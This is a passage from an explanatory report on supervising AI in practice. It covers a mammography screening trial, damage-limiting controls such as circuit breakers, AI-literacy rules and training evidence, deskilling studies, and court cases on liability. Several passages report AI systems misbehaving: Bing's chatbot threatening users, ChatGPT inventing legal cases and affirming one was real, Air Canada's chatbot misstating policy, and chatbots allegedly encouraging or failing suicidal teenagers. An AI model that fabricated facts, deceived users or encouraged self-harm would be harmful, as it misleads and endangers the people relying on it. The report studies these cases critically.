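Selective review may also be unfair. Six of the remaining errors are in files that nobody opened, and the people affected may reasonably object that no person looked at their case. An easy way to appeal would help, but Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they ask.

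### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested a similar division of work on real patients. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the trial, half the women received this standard double reading. For the other half, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the higher-scoring images. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

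This arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If two readings per examination is the standard, that leaves about 1.1 readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The researchers checked partway through whether the method was safe, using an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which is described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. At that stage the difference in detection was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

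Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some might never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022:

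| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial showed that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but left open whether it is better. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), though there was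 no such gain for cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Most of the additional cancers detected were small and invasive, which suggests a real benefit and not just the detection of harmless cancers, which would also raise sensitivity.

MASAI comes close to the kind of evidence Green asks for, because it compared people working with AI against the existing standard instead of testing the software alone. But it had no group in which the AI worked by itself, so it can't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected. Conditions were also unusually good, because the software had one narrow task and the researchers could count the cancers that screening missed. Most of those cancers eventually come to light, whereas few benefits offices ever learn how many people they wrongly refused.

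Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that getting started in principle only requires integrating the software into existing IT systems. A hospital that did this but left out the rule for sharing the readings would be using a setup the trial didn't test.

### Between trusting the system and approving everything

MASAI kept a radiologist on every examination, which many deployers can't afford. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list measures between leaving safety to the AI and having a person approve everything. Most come from older fields such as safety engineering and computer security. The table applies six of these measures to the benefits office.

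| Measure | How it works | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | People test the system before launch and at intervals | Staff run it on 500 old applications for which they know the right answer |
| Monitoring | Staff learn quickly when the system departs from its usual behaviour | The caseworker gets an alert when refusals rise above their normal range |
| Fail-safe | A system that malfunctions falls back to a safe state | Existing tenants keep receiving their payments during a breakdown |
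| Circuit breaker | The system stops automatically when it crosses a set limit | After 60 refusals in an hour, it sends no more |
| Least privilege | The system has only the access it needs | It can read an applicant's income but can't change bank details |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system did | It suspends a payment and closes the file only after 30 days |

Several of these measures, including circuit breakers and least privilege, reduce the problem Bainbridge identified because they don't rely on somebody staying alert. Regulators introduced market circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Microsoft set a cruder limit in February 2023, after its Bing chatbot had threatened users and professed love for a journalist. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau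 and Millstone, 2026) recounts that the company restricted the number of turns in a conversation.

But these measures mainly limit the damage from bad decisions and do little to prevent them. A circuit breaker would stop 200 wrong refusals in one morning, but it would miss one wrong refusal a day for a year. Only an audit or a careful reviewer is likely to find those. Someone also has to choose the breaker's limit, and if it is too low, the system will keep stopping for no good reason and staff will learn to restart it without checking. Reversing a decision may also not undo the harm to the applicant. If a family loses its flat in February because a payment stopped, restoring the payment in April won't get the flat back.

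Automatic measures can also hide problems. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault until nobody can control it, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If the benefits system loses its connection to the tax records and fills in an average income instead, the letters will still go out on time and the daily figures may look normal. It would be better for the system to stop and report the missing data.

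An audit stops being valid when conditions change. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an AI agent behaves consistently because it works in stable conditions, and that people are mistaken to treat this consistency as a sign of character. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but the practical advice is sound. A good record with housing benefit is little evidence of how the system will handle disability benefit, so the city needs a new audit before extending the system.

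Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to spread mainly through market forces, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation to support this. Their expectation is plausible when the deployer bears the losses from errors, as a bank does when it lends to people who can't repay. It is much less plausible for the benefits office, where the applicants are the ones harmed and can't apply elsewhere.

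"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does the work. If so, many more people will have a job like that of the operator of an automated plant, which Bainbridge described as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or keep the abilities it requires.

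## Training people to use AI, and keeping their skills

If more people are going to supervise AI for a living, they will need training, and they will need to stay good enough at the work to notice the AI's mistakes. *AI literacy* is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system well and recognise its limits. For example, a hospital pharmacist might use a chatbot to look for dangerous combinations of drugs. Training can teach her to operate the system, such as by giving it the patient's full list of medicines. It can teach her to judge the output by learning what mistakes chatbots tend to make and checking its warnings against a reference work. It can also teach her which drugs don't mix, so that she can do the task without AI.

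A pharmacist needs to know both the chatbot and pharmacology to judge the chatbot's output. A general warning that chatbots invent facts is useful, but she needs pharmacology to recognize that a particular drug interaction on her screen is invented. Pharmacology takes years to learn and changes slowly, while she can learn to operate a chatbot in hours, though part of that training goes out of date whenever the developer changes the product.

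### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required developers and deployers to address their employees' AI literacy, whatever the size of the company and however harmless the system. The original text, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy".

The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The November 2025 proposal would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's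 *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that companies don't need standardised courses, outside certification or a dedicated AI officer. But it recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care if somebody is harmed.

The old wording aimed at a result, though a vague one, while the new wording requires only effort. A firm with low-risk systems could fairly argue that it had complied by showing everyone a half-hour video and filing the attendance list. Neither version required firms to check whether their employees can catch an AI's mistakes. Article 26 will require more for people who oversee high-risk systems, but not before December 2027.

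### What the frameworks teach

Article 4 doesn't set a syllabus, but other bodies have written some. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), or the AILit Framework, covers primary and secondary education. It lists 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a voluntary framework for workers in February, with five content areas, mostly about generative AI.

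| | School framework | Workforce framework |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the system | Pupils compare two prompts and work out why one got better feedback | Workers learn to supply context, structure a prompt and refine the result |
| Judging the output | Pupils decide whether to accept, revise or reject an answer, and justify the decision | Workers check facts, look for gaps and faulty logic, and ask whether the output serves its purpose |
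| Doing the task without AI | Some exercises have pupils produce their own ideas or calculations before they look at the AI's | Workers apply expertise that they already have |
| Deciding whether to use AI | A separate competence | Part of exploring what AI can do |

The school framework gives more attention to when not to use AI. In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" and defend their choice. Older pupils also look at how an app might use "streaks" or overly agreeable replies to keep them coming back, which is useful because chatbots can be sycophantic. The U.S. Department of Labor has a more practical aim, and suggests that workers first try AI on routine tasks such as drafting emails and compare the result with how they would normally do the work.

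The school framework also teaches the tool view as fact. Pupils at the basic level learn that AI is "a non-human tool" without authentic understanding. This is a reasonable correction for a child who thinks a chatbot is a friend, but it teaches little about what an AI agent may do with a credit card. The framework is more careful elsewhere, where it teaches that ethical use depends on how developers designed the system as well as what the user intends.

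Neither framework makes the ability to work without AI a goal in its own right. Schools can leave that to other lessons, where pupils still learn to write and calculate, but workplaces have no equivalent. The Department of Labor wants training to strengthen critical thinking and make use of expertise. Even so, someone whose employer follows its framework exactly could go for years without doing her job unaided.

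### Whether training works

The most informative trials have involved doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model on its own did better than both groups, so perhaps the doctors had an excellent tool and didn't know how to use it.

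Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of AI training. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later study, reports that AI may help doctors more when they have had AI literacy training.

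That is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two trials, but not the only one. The doctors without AI in Pakistan scored more than 30 points lower than their counterparts in the American trial, so the model had far more room to help. The two trials also used different models and cases. Above all, Qazi and colleagues compared doctors who had the model with doctors who didn't. To measure the training's effect, they would have had to give the same model to doctors with and without training.

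*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a second trial in 2025, which examined what trained doctors do when the AI is wrong. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The researchers randomly divided 50 physicians into two groups. One group received correct AI advice on all six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

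So AI errors still misled doctors who had recently studied how to evaluate AI output. All the participants had completed the training, so we don't know whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. The same researchers have since started looking beyond training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that trained physicians still need help matching their scrutiny to the AI's accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 72 trained physicians to judge six cases with or without a behavioural nudge.

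The Boston Consulting Group experiment randomly assigned some of the consultants with GPT-4 to also receive a short overview of how to use it. On the problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and only about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the overview. A brief lesson in prompting is much less than 20 hours of training, and this was a single problem. But the result suggests that teaching people to operate a system can make them rely on it more without making them better at judging it.

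Knowing about AI doesn't seem to make people better at judging their own performance either. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants got about three more problems right than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. Participants rated their own literacy, so this correlation could arise because some people overrate both their literacy and their performance, even if knowing about AI does no harm. Still, this study and METR's, in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, are reasons not to evaluate a training course by asking participants how confident they feel.

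Skill at the task itself protects people more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
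|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many mammograms right as the beginners. An employer who looked only at cases where the AI was right would conclude that experience no longer matters. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But it supports the idea that the best preparation for judging an AI's output is being able to do the task yourself, which people may stop learning if they use AI for everything.

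### Learning a skill with AI

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill from letting a machine do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. An experienced accountant who lets AI reconcile the books may get rusty, but a trainee who does the same may never learn how. The evidence on trainees is better because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI and test them afterwards.

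*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. After a teacher had gone over a mathematics topic, the students practised it in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook, some also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutoring version. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the tutoring version had been told to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers had given it the correct solutions and common student mistakes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

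| | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook only | Exam score without AI, compared with notes and textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the plain chatbot often simply asked for the answer. They did better in practice but worse in the exam, and did not think they had learned less. The tutoring version prevented this harm, which shows how much a developer's or school's choice of design can matter even when the students and the underlying model are the same.

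Students had very high practice scores with the tutoring version, but they learned only about as much from it as from their notes. The plain chatbot had neither hints nor teachers' solutions, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two made the tutoring version less harmful. The trial also took place in one school and one subject, with exams soon after practice.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with adults. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete programming tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for the Python language. Half could use an AI assistant, and the rest wrote the code by hand. Immediately afterwards, both groups took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, as Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*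 reports. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. According to PPC Land, participants without AI ran into three times as many errors, including some that corresponded to quiz questions. They probably learned from having to fix them, so saving beginners from frustration may mean they learn less. Programmers also need debugging skills to check what an AI has written.

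How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that four participants who handed nearly everything to the AI averaged below 40% on the quiz. Five who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65%, about the same as the people who worked by hand. The review warns that these groups are too small to support strong conclusions. The participants also chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

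The quiz tested people within minutes of finishing the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasts. A programmer who uses Trio every week for a year might catch up. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the results even though they don't help sell coding assistants, so bias in favour of its products is unlikely to explain them.

### Losing a skill to AI

Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who were already skilled at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) compares the examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the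 three months after.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But something other than AI may have changed at the same time. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and they had no comparison centres without it. The patients examined in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI in the second period was about 25%, also lower than the rate without AI in the first. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that even AI could not make up for it, or the patients were different. The doctors may also have missed more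 adenomas because they were tired, as the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

If AI did cause the decline, it seems more likely that doctors became less attentive than that they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Doctors who are used to AI pointing things out may search less carefully when it is off. This would differ from the slow loss of practice that Bainbridge described in plant operators, and it might be easier to reverse. To find out, researchers would need to assign some centres to start using AI later than others, and follow the same doctors for several years.

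### The calculator argument

Some people reply that losing skills to machines is normal and mostly harmless. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds. A developer interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) brought up calculators when discussing skills programmers may be losing to AI. Similarly, most programmers can't read the machine code their computers run, because the compilers that translate their programs into it work well enough.

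The argument holds when the tool is reliable, available whenever people need it, and easy to check without the lost skill. Calculators meet all three conditions. They almost never make mistakes, they are on every phone, and people can catch a typing error by estimating. Someone who multiplies 47 by 83 and sees 39,010 can round the numbers to 50 and 80, get 4,000, and realise that she must have pressed an extra key. She can do this without knowing long multiplication, but she needs a feeling for numbers, which is one reason schools still teach arithmetic.

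Chatbots meet the conditions much less well. They make mistakes that are hard to predict, and their developers can change or withdraw a model overnight. People can check the results of some tasks but not others. A traveller who has lost the habit of reading timetables can still look up the one train a chatbot recommends, but a doctor who no longer spots adenomas has no simple way to notice that the AI has missed one, because checking requires the skill she has lost.

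The cost of a tool being unavailable is easy to estimate. Suppose AI is available for a share *p* of colonoscopies and raises detection by *g* percentage points above what the doctors used to achieve alone, while they do *l* points worse than before when it is unavailable. Patients are better off overall only if:

p × g > (1 − p) × l

If the loss is the six-point drop in Poland, AI that is available for 90% of examinations has to raise detection by more than 0.67 points to make up for it, which is a small gain. If it is available for only half, it has to raise detection by more than six points. A clinic that uses AI for every examination may therefore do better than one that uses it for half, as long as the AI keeps working. The calculation leaves out unnoticed AI failures, when the lost skill would matter most.

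Defenders of the calculator argument can fairly say that AI is becoming more reliable. If it eventually makes so few mistakes that human reviewers would introduce more errors than they remove, there is little point in keeping thousands of people in practice to review it. Someone would still have to verify that the AI is this reliable and retest it after every update, but a small group of specialists could do that, just as a few engineers still understand compilers. A profession could reasonably let most of its members lose a skill as long as it deliberately keeps a group who have it. At present, firms risk letting the skill go before the AI is reliable enough, and without deciding who should keep it.

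### Practices that keep skills alive

The practices people usually recommend have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Practice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in place of answers | A maths chatbot asks for the next step | One randomised trial in a school, where a tutoring version prevented harm but did not improve learning |
| Asking for explanations | A programmer asks why the code needs a certain line | A pattern among a few programmers, who chose this themselves |
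| Trying first | A trainee writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's | Experiments show less overreliance, but none of the studies here tests whether it preserves skills |
| Practising on wrong answers | A course includes planted errors and reveals them afterwards | Not yet tested as a way to train AI users in any trial described here |
| Scheduled work without AI | A doctor does one clinic a week with the AI off | Not yet tested, and the Polish results give some reason for doubt |

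Beginners have the strongest reason to limit their use of AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, using AI saved participants two minutes at most and lowered their quiz scores by about a quarter, a poor result for anyone who was there to learn. A software firm could have new employees write their first features by hand, then let them use an assistant for explanations, and let it write code for them once they can repair that code themselves. The evidence on learning supports this sequence, but no trial has tested it. It would also reduce the firm's output, which a manager with a target to double output may not accept.

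Training in which people practise on wrong answers should be properly tested. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned which assistants to trust only when they found out the correct answer. People seldom find it out in real work, but a trainer can tell them. The pharmacist's trainer could give her 50 chatbot reports on drug interactions, ten of them with planted errors, and show her after each one what she had missed. Medical schools have begun to try structured exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot. It notes that researchers have so far done little to evaluate the risks of AI at this stage of training.

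Scheduled work without AI may not be enough to prevent deskilling, though people often recommend it by analogy with pilots who fly by hand to stay in practice. The Polish doctors were still doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. If AI did cause the decline, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it. Perhaps sessions without AI only help when somebody measures the results and tells the doctors how they did, or when doctors know that the session is for practice and search more carefully.

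Measuring how well people work without AI is worthwhile in any case. A clinic can check each doctor's unaided detection rate every few months, and a software team can ask its members to find a bug by hand now and then. One person's results can vary widely by chance. A doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients could easily find them in anywhere from 19% to 37% of a sample of 100, so the clinic would need to combine several doctors' results or wait for more examinations before drawing conclusions. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a possible decline only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI, and a clinic that uses AI for every patient cannot make that comparison.

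## Who is responsible when an AI causes harm

If a clinic's AI fails to mark a growth and the doctor misses it too, the patient can't sue the software. On the tool view, a person or a company has to answer for the harm, because a tool can't pay damages or lose its licence. But this principle doesn't determine which one. The doctor made the diagnosis, the clinic bought the system and decided how much time doctors have for each patient, and the developer trained the model.

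Most claims for compensation rest on *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Many legal systems add *strict liability* for defective products, under which the manufacturer pays for injuries a defect causes even if nobody was careless. Lawyers therefore argue a great deal about whether a chatbot is a product.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Courts have dealt most often with users, especially lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper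 in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

The High Court in London took the same position in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). A barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the judges did not determine how the citations had got there. In a second case, heard alongside it, a solicitor had filed 18 nonexistent authorities from research his client had done with AI. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They wrote that guidance alone was not enough, and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such filings.

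The American Bar Association had set out lawyers' duties in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It applies existing professional rules to generative AI:

- Lawyers must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.
- They need the client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a system that learns from what users type.
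- They must correct false statements they have made to a court.
- Managers must set clear policies on AI and supervise the people who use it.
- A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the 15 minutes it took to instruct the AI and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved.

The opinion is advisory, and state courts and bars make the binding rules. At least one state has since amended its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Paying for a specialist product doesn't remove the problem. The same article cites research that found legal research systems invented or misstated material at rates of 17% to 33%.

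The argument for holding the user responsible is fairly strong when the user is a lawyer. Lawyers are trained, they choose to use the AI, and they can look up a case name in a database within a minute or two. Some still don't check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

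In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that when the court ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation. Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment in February 2026, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

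### Do sanctions deter?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that an AI made up. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions in the database | New entries per day, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | 1 (during May) |
| December 2025 | 712 | 3 (since May) |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | 5 (since December) |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | 5 (since June) |

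The May 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), the December total from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the June total from The Straits Times, and the latest from Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor that examined the database.

Judging by these numbers, sanctions seem at first sight to have failed. After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would stop lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Lawyers can hardly have missed the news by 2026.

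But the database counts decisions, and to measure deterrence we would need the share of AI-assisted filings that contain fakes. If lawyers and litigants filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents in 2026 as in May 2025, five new entries a day instead of one would mean the error rate had halved. Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch more fakes. Many entries concern people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. The pace seems to have levelled off in 2026, which might be an early sign that sanctions or better tools are working, though courts often rule months after the filing.

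There are two reasons to doubt that fines alone will do it. The first is that many are small. A lawyer who cares only about money will check citations if:

cost of checking < chance of a fake × chance that someone notices × penalty

Suppose looking up every case in a brief takes an hour, worth $300. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and the court or the opponent notices half of these, checking saves money only when the penalty exceeds $6,000. Neither the fine in *Mata* nor the one in Louisiana was that high. These probabilities are hypothetical, but larger penalties can make checking worthwhile. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports an order against an Ontario lawyer that, according to an expert, is the highest of its kind in Canada. Lawyers can also lose their jobs. National Law Review's *Don't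 Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) recounts that a federal prosecutor with thirty years of experience resigned in March 2026 over a brief with fabricated quotations.

The other reason is that deterrence only works on people who know they are taking a risk. The Louisiana lawyer believed Claude's output was accurate. People in the reliance experiments also accepted confident wrong answers when nobody told them the right one, and a heavier fine doesn't help someone notice a mistake.

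Automatic checking may be more effective. Charlotin has built a program that checks references, and a court could run something similar on every document it receives. That would catch cases that don't exist, though it would be less reliable with real cases that a brief misdescribes. The *Ayinde* judges' demand that managers act is also promising, because a firm can require everyone to check citations. Having to pay when its lawyers file invented citations gives a firm a reason to do so. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, one of the largest American law firms paid over $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees after one of its lawyers twice filed invented citations.

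### Air Canada's chatbot

Customers usually don't have a lawyer's training or duties. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. A chatbot on the site told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline explained that it did not give the discount after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

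Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

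The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. Checking an AI's output against an independent source is good advice for Moffatt, but Air Canada can't rely on his failure to do so. The airline had chosen to answer customers with a chatbot and could have tested it, corrected it or switched it off.

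A small claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary law and would probably hold in most places. The small size of each loss is more of a problem. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose $650 each, and only 2% of them claim. The customers lose $650,000 in total and the company pays $13,000, which may be less than it would cost to fix the chatbot. Liability gives a deployer the right incentive only if enough customers claim, or if a regulator or a class action combines the small losses.

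### When the family sues the developer

In the best-known cases against developers, families blame a chatbot for a death, often a suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had formed an intense attachment to one of them before he died. She alleged that the company had not built in proper safety measures or responded adequately when he spoke of harming himself.

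Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the US First Amendment protects speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' side, says the question is still open. The second reading is safer, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would be enough to win. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability*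 (2026) adds that the ruling let claims continue against a company further up the supply chain, so a developer might not avoid liability by selling its technology through someone else's app.

No jury decided the case. In January, Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia and four other families had settled with the company, its founders and Google. The terms weren't available. In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. An American bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company and makes people with claims wait alongside its other creditors, so a victim can end up with little or nothing even when a court finds the right party responsible.

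*Raine v. OpenAI* more directly tests the claim that safety depends on the user. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. In November, OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone from bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

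Misuse can be a good defence, for example when someone uses a ladder as a bridge between two roofs, but in California it defeats a product claim only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is not extraordinary for distressed teenagers to confide in a chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people out of 800 million. The estimate came after Raine's death, but OpenAI knew long before then that unhappy people used its product. The warnings could help either side, because they show that the company had tried to protect users, but also that its system had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

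None of this proves that ChatGPT caused the death. His parents still have to show that there was a defect or a lack of reasonable care, and that he would probably have lived without that failing. Courts have often regarded suicide as the person's own act. So far the court has only organised the litigation. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge coordinated 12 suits, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that by July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

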